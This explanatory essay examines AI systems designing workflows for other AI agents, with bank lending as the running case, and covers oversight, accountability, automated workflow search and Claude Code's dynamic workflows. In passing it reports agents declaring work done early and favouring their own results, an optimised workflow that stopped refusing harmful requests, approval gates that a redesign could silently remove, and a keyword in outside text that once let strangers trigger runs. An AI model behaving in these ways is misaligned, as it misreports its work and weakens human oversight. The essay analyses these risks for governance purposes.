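# Should AI Systems Design the Workflows Other AI Systems Follow? Oversight and Accountability in Finance and Other High-Stakes Institutions

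## What it means to design a workflow, and who answers for one in a bank

A workflow is the series of steps an organisation follows to do a piece of work, including their order, the rules for branching, the checks and the points where a person has to approve. Banks follow workflows to open accounts, refuse loans and report suspicious transfers. AI systems can now write workflows for other AI systems to carry out. Whether a bank should let them do so depends partly on the technology, but also on who could check the work and who would have to explain it when it went wrong.

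The systems that carry out the steps are often agents, meaning AI systems that receive a goal and then choose and take actions to reach it, such as searching a database or sending a letter. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes financial automation as moving from single predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, to the whole chain of tasks around them, from gathering information to monitoring what happens after the decision. As agents take over more of that chain, more depends on how someone has arranged them.

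### A loan application

A hypothetical bank makes consumer loans of up to $50,000. An intake agent reads the application and the attached payslips. A second agent checks the applicant's identity, and a third assesses income and debts and decides whether to grant the loan. If it refuses, a fourth agent drafts the letter giving the reasons. If it decides to lend more than $25,000, work stops until a loan officer accepts or rejects the decision. That stop is an approval gate, a point that nothing passes until a named person has decided.

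The decision whether to lend Maria Ortiz $12,000 for a car is made within this workflow. The workflow designer is whoever or whatever decides how the workflow itself operates. That includes setting the threshold at $25,000 rather than $10,000, putting the identity check before the credit assessment, choosing who may overturn a refusal, and deciding what the bank stores about each case and for how long.

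Until recently, the designer of a workflow was a person almost by definition. *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) still defines a workflow as a sequence of steps, including approvals, that humans set in advance, and contrasts it with an agent that chooses its own route. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for improving workflows automatically, defines a workflow as any executable organisation of steps, with no mention of a human designer. Its structure is the set of components, their dependence on one another and the flow of information between them. The survey's definition is more useful here because AI agents can now design workflows.

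### Why the design limits later oversight

Suppose the credit agent refuses Ortiz a small loan because it misread a payslip. The gate sends a loan officer only the large loans that the agents want to grant, so no one reviews her refusal, and even an excellent officer would have no chance to correct the mistake.

The arrangement of agents can also change the verdicts themselves. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, tested this with 32 constructed cases in credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio management. Han gave the same language model the same cases twice, once as a single agent and once as a chain of ten, with the model's randomness turned off. Each arrangement repeated its own verdicts perfectly, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Since each case allowed just two or three answers, that is little better than chance. Han calls the arrangement a hidden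 policy layer. A bank that rearranged its agents in this way would have changed its lending policy without anyone approving the change. The model had three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a bank can learn little about its own system from the exact rate of agreement.

The same experiments also show that monitoring for consistency can mislead. With randomness back on, Han lengthened the chain step by step. Verdicts became less repeatable at five agents and then steadier again at forty, partly because the system had stopped distinguishing between cases. At forty agents it escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that a single agent had cleared.

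Designing a workflow also means deciding how to keep its records. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical loan application that four agents process, each writing to its own database. In one database, an investigator finds a credit score of 738, a preliminary debt-to-income ratio of 32% and a recommendation to go on to income verification. Nothing in that entry links it to what happened next, so the investigator has to match application numbers by hand across the other databases. Someone chose that layout, probably for engineering convenience, long before anybody wanted to investigate.

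Han puts a lower bound on what a bank must keep. Let Y be the verdict, T the process that led to it (counting only the differences an auditor cares about) and B the retained record. Reconstruction requires

H(B) ≥ H(T | Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In words, the record must hold at least as much information as the verdict leaves open. If eight equally likely routes all end in "refused", the bank needs at least three bits to tell which one Ortiz's application took. Meeting the bound guarantees nothing, since a bank can store terabytes of irrelevant data, but falling below it means that no later effort will recover the route.

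Even a full record may not let the bank reproduce a decision if the workflow's designer chose a model that the vendor can replace. Han ran the 32 cases through four successive releases of one commercial model over 185 days. The first two releases gave the same verdicts, but agreement with the original verdicts fell to about 91% with later ones.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give a general reason why these early choices matter so much. Reviewing each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern catches some harms too late. So they want people to exercise control in advance as well, by setting rules, limits and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case to a person, and to revise those rules after seeing the results. They build on an older account of supervising machines,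 which divides the supervisor's job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. As automation grows, the emphasis shifts from monitoring to the planning and teaching that come before and the learning that comes after. Their argument is philosophical, and they discuss the danger that rules set in advance give only an illusion of control. If they are broadly right, a bank that delegates workflow design to an AI system gives up the most important part of the supervisor's job.

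### Four degrees of delegation

A bank can hand over design a little or almost entirely, and four degrees are worth keeping apart.

**People design with AI help.** The head of consumer lending draws the loan workflow and asks a model to look for missing branches or to write the code for the identity check. Bulycheva and Schmedders recommend something close to this: design the process as if AI did not exist, then put language models into the steps where understanding language adds value. (Bulycheva works for a software vendor, and they support the advice with worked illustrations, not a trial.)

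**AI proposes and people approve.** An AI system studies a year of loan files and suggests raising the threshold for human approval to $30,000. A committee accepts, amends or rejects the suggestion. *A-SAW* (2026) describes such an arrangement for software architecture and places it at about level four on a ten-point scale of automation, where the computer suggests one option and a person decides what to do with it. A lending prototype in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) comes near this degree. It extracts machine-readable rules from a lender's written policies and tests applications against them. It caught most of the known exceptions to policy, but it also raised some false alarms and tended to interpret the requirements conservatively. Interpreting a lending policy conservatively is itself a design decision, because it determines which applicants get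 flagged.

**AI continually redesigns the workflow to meet an objective.** The objective is a score that the automated designer tries to raise, such as the share of applications decided within an hour, minus expected losses. People choose the score and perhaps some limits, but do not approve each new version. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) shows this in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion tasks. The workflow is ordinary program code that stays fixed during an interaction. Afterwards, an agent may rewrite it based on the records and the outcome. A person could in principle read the version in use, though this could be a lot of work, since the final bargaining program made about 38 strategic judgments for each action it took.

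**AI writes a new workflow for each case.** Ortiz's application gets its own workflow, and the next applicant's may have different checks in a different order. *RobustFlow* (2025) distinguishes methods that produce one workflow for a whole family of tasks from methods that produce one per query. Some systems also edit the workflow while it is running. Of the 34 representative methods that Yue and colleagues list, 23 settle at least part of the structure at run time, when the system is handling a real case, and the other 11 settle it all beforehand, at design time. Yue and colleagues see advantages in both approaches. A fixed workflow is easier to inspect, and people can check it before it goes live, but it can break when the tools or the cases change.

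How much power the agents have inside the workflow is a separate question, which Han grades on a scale from assisting, through recommending and acting with approval, to acting alone. A system can be low on this scale and high on the other. For example, a credit agent might only recommend, with a loan officer making every decision, while another AI system changes each night which facts the officer sees.

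### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is the ability of people to understand, check, stop and correct a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an organisation must deliberately assign people to monitor and intervene, and that those people need enough understanding to see when to act and the means to do so. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or firm to explain what happened and bear the consequences. The loan example shows that a bank can have either one without the other, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

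Suppose the bank buys its loan workflow from a vendor, and Ortiz is refused a loan because of a check that nobody at the bank knew was there. The bank still has to give her a reason and answer a supervisor's questions, so it is accountable for a workflow it did not oversee. McKenzie's opinion piece *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (2026) warns that banks are getting into this position with AI generally. Reliance on outside designs is common in American mortgage lending. Han examined 24.4 million applications from 2019 to 2023 in the six largest reporting states and found that two systems, both belonging to government-sponsored mortgage companies, evaluated between 78% and 90% of all automated credit decisions each year. The filings don't show how well the lenders understand those two systems.

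Now suppose the bank built the workflow itself and has a capable team watching it. The team notices that the identity agent keeps rejecting people with two surnames, stops it and has it repaired by the afternoon. The oversight is good, but sixty people have already been refused, and no manager is responsible for writing to them, reopening their cases or explaining the error to anyone outside. A court might later hold the bank liable, but nobody inside the bank answers for the error. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a harsher version of this worry, that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm.

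An approval gate can fail to solve either problem, even when it appears to solve both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who approved 300 of an agent's proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The book borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who absorbs the blame for a failure without the authority or information to prevent it. It argues that under European data protection law the firm remains accountable regardless of what the reviewer approves, though no court has yet divided responsibility between a firm and its reviewer. It also favors correcting the error earlier, at the point where the agent brought a bad inference into its plan. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reaches a compatible view through its definitions, under which a system can have a human in every decision and still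 lack human oversight.

*LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability measures, lists what would make the gate worth having: evidence, information about uncertainty, citations to the sources an AI system used and clear criteria for the decision. A workflow designer can provide or omit each of these. The paper also warns that human review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads too smoothly, although most independent evaluations of accountability measures were done under simulated conditions.

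### Who answers for what in a bank

Banks had a division of labour for such problems well before they used AI agents. The Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, published its *Corporate governance principles for banks* in 2015. The principles are based on what the industry calls three lines of defence. The first line is the business that makes the loans, whose head is the business owner of the loan workflow and answers for its results. The second is risk and compliance staff, who do not report to the lending business and can object to what it does. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs.

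The board oversees all of them. *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, states that the board has ultimate responsibility for the bank's strategy, financial soundness and risk management, and that it approves the appointment or dismissal of the chief risk officer, directly or through its risk committee. The supervisor, a public authority outside the bank, examines the bank and can require changes.

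Validation is a check of a model or system by people independent of those who built it, normally before first use and again after significant changes. For the loan workflow, validators would check whether the credit agent's assessments match what borrowers later do, and whether the refusal letters give the real reasons. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good validation of conventional models but does not cover generative or agentic AI.

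None of these roles covers an AI system that designs workflows. A bank cannot dismiss an AI system for a bad design, and a supervisor cannot usefully question it, so someone at the bank will have to answer for a design they did not make. Baum and colleagues would hold that person answerable even without fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. How much of a chance they had depends on how much the bank delegated to the system. A committee that reads a proposal has a chance to take precautions, but a business owner whose workflow changed overnight may not.

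People also design bad workflows, and banks leave them running for years, so an AI designer has to do better than what banks have now, not meet an ideal. For each case, the question is which design decisions a bank can hand to AI, and to what degree, while people can still understand, check, stop and correct the work and someone can still give an honest account of it.

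## Programs that search for better workflows: from Meta Agent Search to Meta-Harness

Much of the evidence for letting AI design workflows comes from programs that search for them. A person supplies tasks with known answers and a rule for scoring attempts. The program writes a workflow, tries it on the tasks and uses the results to write another. Some workflows found this way have outscored ones that researchers built by hand.

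Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, divide this kind of search into three parts. The search space is the set of workflows that the program is able to write. The search algorithm is its method of choosing what to try next. The evaluation function scores each candidate, and so sets the objective. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, put the idea in one line:

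W* = arg max G(W, T), over all W in S,

where S is the search space, T the task and G the evaluation function. W* is the workflow in S with the highest score on the task.

People still choose S and G, and those choices would matter a great deal in a bank. The stop for loans above $25,000 stays in place if the program may change only the wording of each agent's instructions, but a program that may rewrite all the code can delete it. A search that scores only speed and losses will tend to delete the stop if it doesn't prevent enough losses to make up for the time spent waiting for a loan officer.

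### The loop and its first versions

Hu and colleagues chose the widest possible space. Their program, Meta Agent Search, writes workflows in the programming language Python, which can express any procedure that a computer can carry out. It works like this:

1. The program fills an archive with well-known hand-made designs and their scores.
2. A language model, called the meta agent because it designs other agents, reads the archive. It describes a new idea in words, writes it as code and checks its draft twice for novelty.
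3. The program runs the new workflow on practice questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five tries at mending it.
4. The program scores the answers and stores the code in the archive with its score.
5. The meta agent reads the enlarged archive and proposes again, for 25 or 30 rounds.

In the main tests, GPT-4 designed the workflows and the weaker GPT-3.5 carried them out. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the best workflow from the search scored 79.4 out of 100, against 65.8 for the best of seven hand-made designs. On school maths problems in several languages, the search's best workflow got 53.4% right, against 39.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the lead was three points, about the size of the margin of error. The best maths workflow also scored 69.5% against 43.6% on a different set of maths problems, so its advantage was not limited to one test. But both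 models are now obsolete, and Hu and colleagues tested only questions that a system answers in one step.

AFlow changed the search algorithm. It builds a tree in which every node is a complete workflow and every branch is an edit. In each round the program selects a workflow, a language model edits its code or instructions, and the program runs the new version several times. It then records with the parent workflow whether the edit helped, so that the model can avoid repeating a failure. The program selects workflow i from among the n candidates (the best few so far and the blank starting template) with probability

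P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where sᵢ is the workflow's score, s_max is the highest score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. In words, the candidates share a fifth of the probability equally, and the rest leans towards the high scorers. A workflow that looks mediocre still gets a chance to lead somewhere.

AFlow also searches a smaller space, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the model, its randomness and the output format, and supplied ready-made building blocks such as "review and revise". Across six benchmarks in maths, coding and question answering, AFlow beat hand-designed methods by 5.7% on average and earlier automated ones by 19.5%. On some tasks, its workflows let small models outperform GPT-4o at 4.55% of the running cost.

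### Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave the designer far more to read. A harness is the code around an AI model that controls its inputs, tools, memory and checks. Researchers often use the word for what a bank would call a workflow.

The designer here is a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 4.6 model. It works in a folder that holds every earlier candidate's full code, scores and execution traces (step-by-step records of prompts, tool calls and answers). Testing one candidate can produce ten million tokens (words or parts of words) of traces, far more than a model can process at once, so the agent searches the folder with ordinary commands and opens the files it needs. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files before each proposal, mostly code and traces in about equal numbers, plus a few score files. A typical run tries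 about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

The traces mattered most. When Lee and colleagues gave the designer only code and scores on a text-classification task, its median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding summaries written by a model brought this to 34.9%. With the raw traces, it was 50.0%. This is only one task, but the result supports Han's point about records. If an AI designer can't find the fault in a workflow from a summary, a bank's auditors probably can't either.

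Showing a meta agent more history doesn't always help. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested the rule in Meta Agent Search that puts every earlier design in the meta agent's prompt. The resulting workflows averaged 52.2 across four benchmarks, compared with 55.9 when the meta agent saw the seven starting designs but none of its own. Meta-Harness may avoid this problem because its designer chooses which parts of the history to open.

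Lee and colleagues compared Meta-Harness with hand-built systems on three kinds of task:

| Task | Strongest hand-built rival | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text, three datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| The same workflow on nine new datasets | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| 200 olympiad-level maths problems, average of five models | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 89 computer-terminal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% |
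| 89 computer-terminal tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% |

The first row shows the clearest improvement. The biggest gain was in predicting criminal charges from case descriptions (45% against 29%), and the workflow gave the model less than a quarter as much text as its closest rival did.

For the maths problems, the search designed a way of looking up worked solutions to similar problems. Lee and colleagues picked the winning design using one small model and then gave it unchanged to four others. It raised the scores of all five, by an average of 4.7 points compared with no look-up. This is good evidence that a workflow can remain useful when the model it was designed for is replaced. But the search added little, since a standard look-up method had already gained 4.0 points.

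The terminal tasks need more caution, because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They describe this as standard practice for the benchmark, and they checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. Even so, the scores say little about new tasks. (They also could not reproduce the 81.8% of the leading hand-built system from its public code.)

The second row may matter most to a bank. Meta-Harness had the best score on six of the nine new datasets but lost on all three financial ones: tagging numbers in company filings, judging the tone of financial news and sorting customers' banking queries. It lost by between about three and seven points. This could be a coincidence, but an average over all nine datasets is not much use to a bank that does only those three kinds of work.

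### Can people check what the search produces?

The terminal search is unusually well documented. The first two proposals each combined a sensible repair with new instructions telling the agent to clean up after itself, and both lowered the score. In the third round, the designer wrote that the clean-up instructions in both proposals were making agents delete files they still needed. It then tested the repairs alone, which lowered the score much less. After six failures, it stopped changing the existing steps and added one at the start, a command that lists the files and software available on the machine. This addition, about 80 lines of code, produced the best candidate of the run.

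Many human-designed workflows have no such explanation of why a step exists. A validator would still have to treat the log's explanations as hypotheses, because a model's stated reason for a change can be wrong even when the change works.

Lee and colleagues also claim that faults are easier to inspect in code than in a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If a search has overfitted, meaning that it has learned the quirks of its practice questions, a reader may see a suspicious chain of special cases in the code, whereas nobody can read weights in that way.

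Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. They ran Meta-Harness and moved the resulting text-classification workflow to new datasets, including the banking queries. It did worse there than a simple prompt with examples. They read the code and found that it chose its instructions based on the number and length of the possible labels. One set of instructions allowed several labels at once, which suits criminal cases with several charges. The banking queries happened to trigger the same instructions, though each query has exactly one right label. The workflow gave two labels to the query "I need a new card and I live in the United States", so its answer was counted as wrong.

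So the claim holds up, with a condition. The fault was visible in the lines themselves, but Kim and colleagues looked for it only after the scores had fallen. A reviewer reading those lines before launch, without a banking test, could easily have thought them reasonable.

Hu and colleagues argue that automated design can make agents safer because it produces explicit workflows that people can audit, but El and colleagues warn that complex systems inside an automated design loop are difficult to audit or control before deployment. They can both be right, because the difficulty of auditing depends on how much there is to read. Each harness that Meta-Harness produced is 100 to 1,000 lines long. A bank's validators can read one harness, but they can't read sixty per run if the bank starts a new run every week.

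### New ability or steadier performance

A workflow can score higher by helping the model solve problems it could not solve before, which Kim and colleagues call expansion. It can also score higher by making the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve some of the time, which they call elicitation. To separate the two, they ran each system up to 128 times on the same tasks and measured pass@k, the share of tasks a system solves at least once in k attempts. At k = 1, this shows how reliable the system is, and at a large k, it shows how many of the tasks the system can solve at all.

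On the criminal-charges task, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimised workflow beat a model six times its size with the plain workflow by 16 points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts each, the larger model led by 60% to 56%. With the optimised workflow, the small model solved seven tasks it had never solved before, but failed four it had previously solved. Most of the gain came from tasks it could already solve on some attempts.

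Results were better where the workflow decides what information to gather. On one question about a film producer, the original workflow repeated the question as its second search query and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The optimised one searched for the name it had just discovered, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. However, no optimised workflow reached as many of the benchmark's hard questions as a larger model did. When Kim and colleagues ran the search again with more hard questions, single-attempt accuracy rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the number of hard questions within reach stayed the same.

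Elicitation is useful to a lender because a bank normally decides an application once, and Ortiz gains nothing if the system would have read her payslip correctly on a later try. The results on hard cases are more worrying, because the average can rise while unusual applicants benefit little.

A bank could also get steadier answers by running its existing workflow several times instead of redesigning it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a corrected version of the terminal benchmark, using equal budgets and a different search program from Meta-Harness. One attempt with the starting workflow solved 68.2% of the tasks on average. Five attempts, with the model choosing its own best answer, solved 72.3%. Five rounds of redesign solved 67.4%, slightly less than the single attempt. When tests were available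 to identify a correct attempt, repetition solved 82.0% and redesign 69.7%. Redesign did clearly better only in long computer games with unfamiliar rules and plentiful feedback.

This is a serious objection to many of the reported gains, though equal budgets put redesign at a slight disadvantage, because a bank pays for a redesign once but pays for repeated tries on every application. The first comparison is the relevant one for a bank, since it has no answer key for a live application. Even in that comparison, a bank would want the redesigned workflow to beat five tries with the old one before it gave up a design that its staff understood.

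### When the search pays for itself

The search itself is cheap. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts the cost of one AFlow run of up to 20 rounds at about $44. In *FLOWBOT*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured the cost of running AFlow until it found its best workflow on each of six benchmarks, which ranged from five cents to $87.

El and colleagues asked how many cases a workflow must handle before that money comes back. They write the total cost as C₀ + n·Cᵢ, where C₀ is the cost of the design, n the number of cases and Cᵢ the cost of running one case. They then compare the price of a correct answer with that of the best hand-made design. Suppose the old workflow costs c per case and gets a share p of cases right, while the new one costs c′ and gets p′ right. Setting the two prices equal gives

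n = C₀ / (c·p′/p − c′).

The most important figure is the saving per case, which is what the old workflow would have cost for the same number of correct answers minus what the new one costs.

A hypothetical bank workflow costs 1 cent per case and gets 80% of cases right, which is 1.25 cents per correct answer. A search costing $44 finds a workflow that costs 1.1 cents per case and gets 90% right. At the old cost per correct answer, 90% accuracy would cost 1.125 cents per case, so the new workflow saves 0.025 cents per case and the bank breaks even after 176,000 cases. If the new workflow cost 1.2 cents per case, it would cost more per correct answer than the old one, and the bank would never break even.

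That is roughly what El and colleagues found. On two of their four benchmarks, reading comprehension and general knowledge, the best kind of search broke even at about 15,000 cases. It never broke even on the other two, including the maths benchmark, where the new workflows raised accuracy from 38% to 52% but cost too much more to run. They tested one family of search programs and averaged over three runs, so the exact threshold will not carry over to other systems.

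Their measure also counts only the wasted fee as the loss from a wrong answer, but a bank would lose more than that. If each wrong loan decision costs $20 in staff time to correct, ten fewer errors per hundred applications would save $2 per application, and the bank would recover the $44 after 22 applications.

On top of the $44, the bank has to pay validators to test the new workflow and a committee to read their report. If that takes $60,000 of staff time, the break-even point is 60,044 / 1.999, or about 30,000 applications. A bank that redesigns the workflow every month and validates it properly each time therefore needs 30,000 applications a month to break even. It probably needs more, since later redesigns tend to gain less; Yu and colleagues note that such methods often plateau quickly. On these invented but not outlandish figures, almost the whole cost of automated design is the cost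 of people checking it, so a bank that wants nightly redesign will be under pressure to skip the checks.

### The missing accommodation agent

A check can't do much about a responsibility that no agent was given. In *SwarmAgentic*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran Meta Agent Search on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system plans a trip within a budget and other constraints. They published the code of the best workflow the search found. That workflow has an itinerary planner, a budget manager, a dining advisor, an activity coordinator and an agent that assembles the final plan, but no agent responsible for accommodation.

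The budget manager's instructions mention accommodation only as a cost to fit within the budget. No agent checks the room type, the minimum stay, the number of guests or whether the hotel takes pets. Running on GPT-4o, the workflow delivered a plan every time and met 88.5% of the common-sense requirements, but only 8.9% of its plans met every requirement. A human manager who looked only at the delivery rate would not have known that most plans failed at least one requirement.

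Another oddity in the code is that every call in one part goes to the itinerary planner, which rewrites all the agents' proposals, although that part is labeled as a negotiation in which each agent revises its own proposal after hearing from the others. Someone who read only the labels would wrongly think that the dining advisor had taken part in the discussion of its restaurant choices.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose this example to promote their own search program, which reached 32.2%. Their results also support delegation, because the program diagnosed failed plans and added the missing checks. In one run it added a quality-assurance role, a step to verify accommodation and later a budget check, and the success rate rose from 11% to 33%. So an automated designer can repair this kind of omission. The first case is still troubling because the omission survived 30 rounds of search even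 though the benchmark penalised it. In a bank, the equivalent might be a workflow in which no agent is responsible for telling refused applicants how to appeal. If the score doesn't count appeals, the search gets no signal that this step is missing.

### The case for delegation, and where it stops

The evidence supports three arguments for letting AI design workflows. The first is performance. Automated searches have beaten respectable hand-made designs in reading, maths, classification and some command-line tasks, although the gains shrink against stronger comparisons and may not carry over to new kinds of task.

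Speed is a better argument for automated search. A Meta-Harness run takes a few hours, and a bank may need to redesign its workflows often for reasons outside its control. For example, Han's commercial model gave different verdicts after its vendor updated it. A search could propose an adjusted workflow the same day, while a project team might need weeks.

The third argument is that automated design needs less expert labour. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) take this argument furthest in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*. They propose one loop that redesigns an agent's harness and a second loop that redesigns the first, so that adapting an agent to new work would need no human engineering. They work for a company that plans to sell such a product, and the paper contains no results. Lee and colleagues' experience suggests that expertise is still needed, but for writing the designer's instructions.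 Rewriting those instructions improved their searches more than adding rounds did. They advise that the instructions state what is forbidden and what to optimise, and leave the diagnosis to the agent. In a bank, writing them would be a job for someone who knows lending.

None of this evidence comes from an institution that has to account for its decisions. In the benchmarks, no customer can complain, no supervisor can ask questions and nobody has to give reasons. The benchmarks also have answer keys. A bank can't check its decision to refuse Ortiz a loan the way a benchmark checks a maths answer, because it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

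The nearest thing to such a duty is a privacy benchmark that Yu and colleagues used, and its results are mixed. The workflow from their search scored 90.7 and a human-designed one scored 78.6, but the human-designed one reached 96.5 after another program tuned its instructions without changing its steps. Judging by the step names, the human-designed workflow removes private details before it sends a request to an outside model, while the workflow from the search has its privacy step at the end. A bank's privacy officer would object to that order whatever the score, because the bank can't take back a customer's details once it has sent them out.

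A bank could add more goals to the search's objective. Hu and colleagues list cost, delay and safety as possible objectives, though they optimised only performance, and Meta-Harness can trade accuracy against the amount of text it uses. Someone would first have to turn a duty such as "gives the applicant an honest reason" into a number, and the search would then optimise that number. Leaving a duty out is also risky. One workflow that AFlow had optimised for other goals stopped refusing harmful requests. A search at least produces a finished workflow that people can test before using it with customers, which is harder when an AI system writes a new one for every task.

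## Claude Code's dynamic workflows: a new design for each task

In late May 2026, Anthropic released dynamic workflows, a feature of Claude Code that writes a new workflow for each task. Claude Code is also the coding agent that created the designs in Meta-Harness. A user describes a job, and the model writes a program that starts other agents, passes work between them and collects the results. The model writes one design and runs it on the real work, whereas Meta-Harness tries dozens of designs on practice tasks with known answers.

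The feature is available on all of Claude Code's paid plans, through Anthropic's API, and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* adds that it is on by default for Enterprise customers. A bank whose programmers use Claude Code on that plan therefore already has it, unless an administrator has turned it off.

### One run, from request to result

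The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, uses the example of a programmer who wants to find every part of a web service that fails to check whether a user has logged in. The programmer asks for a workflow in ordinary words or types the keyword "ultracode". A setting of the same name leaves the model to decide which tasks need a workflow. (The keyword used to work in text from outside too, such as a comment on a proposed code change, so a stranger could have set off a run. It now works only in a prompt that a person types.)

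The model then writes a script in JavaScript. The documentation's sample is about a dozen lines long. One agent lists the files, another audits each file, and the last line collects the audits.

Depending on the user's settings, Claude Code can show the planned phases before a run and offer to start it, cancel it or display the script. In manual mode it asks before every run, unless the user has opted out of being asked about a saved workflow. In auto mode, which Anthropic recommends for dynamic workflows, it asks only the first time, or not at all if the ultracode setting is also on. A user in auto mode who approves one harmless research job has therefore, in effect, approved every workflow the model designs afterwards.

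A separate program, the runtime, executes the script in the background. Only the agents, not the script, can read files or run commands, and they do so within the permissions the user has set. In auto mode, a classifier reviews what the agents do, and it does not treat the script's instructions to an agent as a request from the user. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise the AI that designed the workflow could authorise its own agents' actions. By default, up to 16 agents can work at once. The user can raise this limit to 256, but no single run can start more than 1,000 agents in total.

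A user can pause or stop a run but can't approve results partway through. The run waits for a person only when an agent needs permission to use a tool. Anthropic advises anyone who wants sign-off between stages to make each stage its own workflow. In the loan example, one workflow would end with the agents' decision to lend $30,000, and a loan officer would have to start the next one. That is a solid approval gate, but it appears in neither script, so an auditor who read only the scripts would not know it existed. A later redesign could also remove the gate by joining the two stages, without deleting anything that looked like an approval.

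The script can also make agents check each other. It can ask a second agent to refute each result, or have several agents attempt the same task and a judge compare their answers in pairs. The user gets one combined answer at the end. Claude Code keeps the script in a file, and the user can save it as a command to run again.

When an agent in the sample script fails, its place in the list of audits stays empty, and the script's last line removes the empty places. A file that no agent managed to audit therefore disappears from the results. A programmer could spot this in the script, but someone who read only the results could not. Anthropic's ready-made research workflow handles the problem better, by listing as unverified any claim its agents could not check.

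### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it by default | How people can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide the work | The model | Describe the division in the request, or edit the script |
| Which AI model does each step | The model, or else the user's current model applies | Ask for a cheaper model; administrators can restrict the choice |
| Whether agents work in separate copies of the files | The model | Ask for it |
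| What to check, and how | The model | Specify the checks, or edit the script |
| When to stop | The model | Set a goal or a token budget; the runtime stops at 1,000 agents |
| What the agents may touch | The user | Permission rules |
| Whether the run starts | The user, depending on the mode | Choose manual mode |

In manual mode, if the user reads the scripts, AI proposes workflows and people approve them. In auto mode with ultracode on, AI writes a new workflow for each task and nobody has to look at it. One employee can switch from the first arrangement to the second by changing settings. An organisation cannot forbid ultracode alone, so it would have to turn off dynamic workflows altogether.

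### Why Anthropic built it

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes three problems that arise when one agent works on a complex task in a single long session. The agent may stop early and declare the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It may drift from the original goal because it repeatedly summarises its own history and each summary loses details, such as an instruction not to do something. It also tends to prefer its own results when judging them.

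A script is a good way to keep a model from stopping early. A loop over 50 items starts an agent for each one, so no model can end the work after 35. Agents with short, narrow tasks also have less history to summarise.

Anthropic also argues that a workflow written in advance has to cover every edge case and so ends up generic, and that the model can now fit one to the task at hand. This argument is weaker in a bank, where workflows are generic partly because two applicants with the same finances should go through the same checks.

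The extra agents cost money. InfoQ's *Anthropic Explains How Claude Builds Its Own Execution Harnesses* quotes one user who called the feature "a very cool way to set tokens on fire". Claude Code displays a warning once a run schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the warning does not stop the run.

### The Bun migration

The largest documented use is the migration of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. This is an insider's account, since Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

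He used about 50 dynamic workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says Bun would have kept fixing bugs one by one rather than spend that year.

Typically one agent wrote code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewers caught an error that would have freed the same memory twice.

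But the main reason anyone could trust a million new lines was a test suite that existed before the rewrite began. Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could be run on both the old version and the new one. On one version of Linux, they make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming by hand that the tests were really running. Anthropic's launch announcement put the pass rate at 99.8%. The new program had to do what the old one did, and few tasks have such an exact standard. Willison (2026), an outside developer, later found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so the new version is in everyday use.

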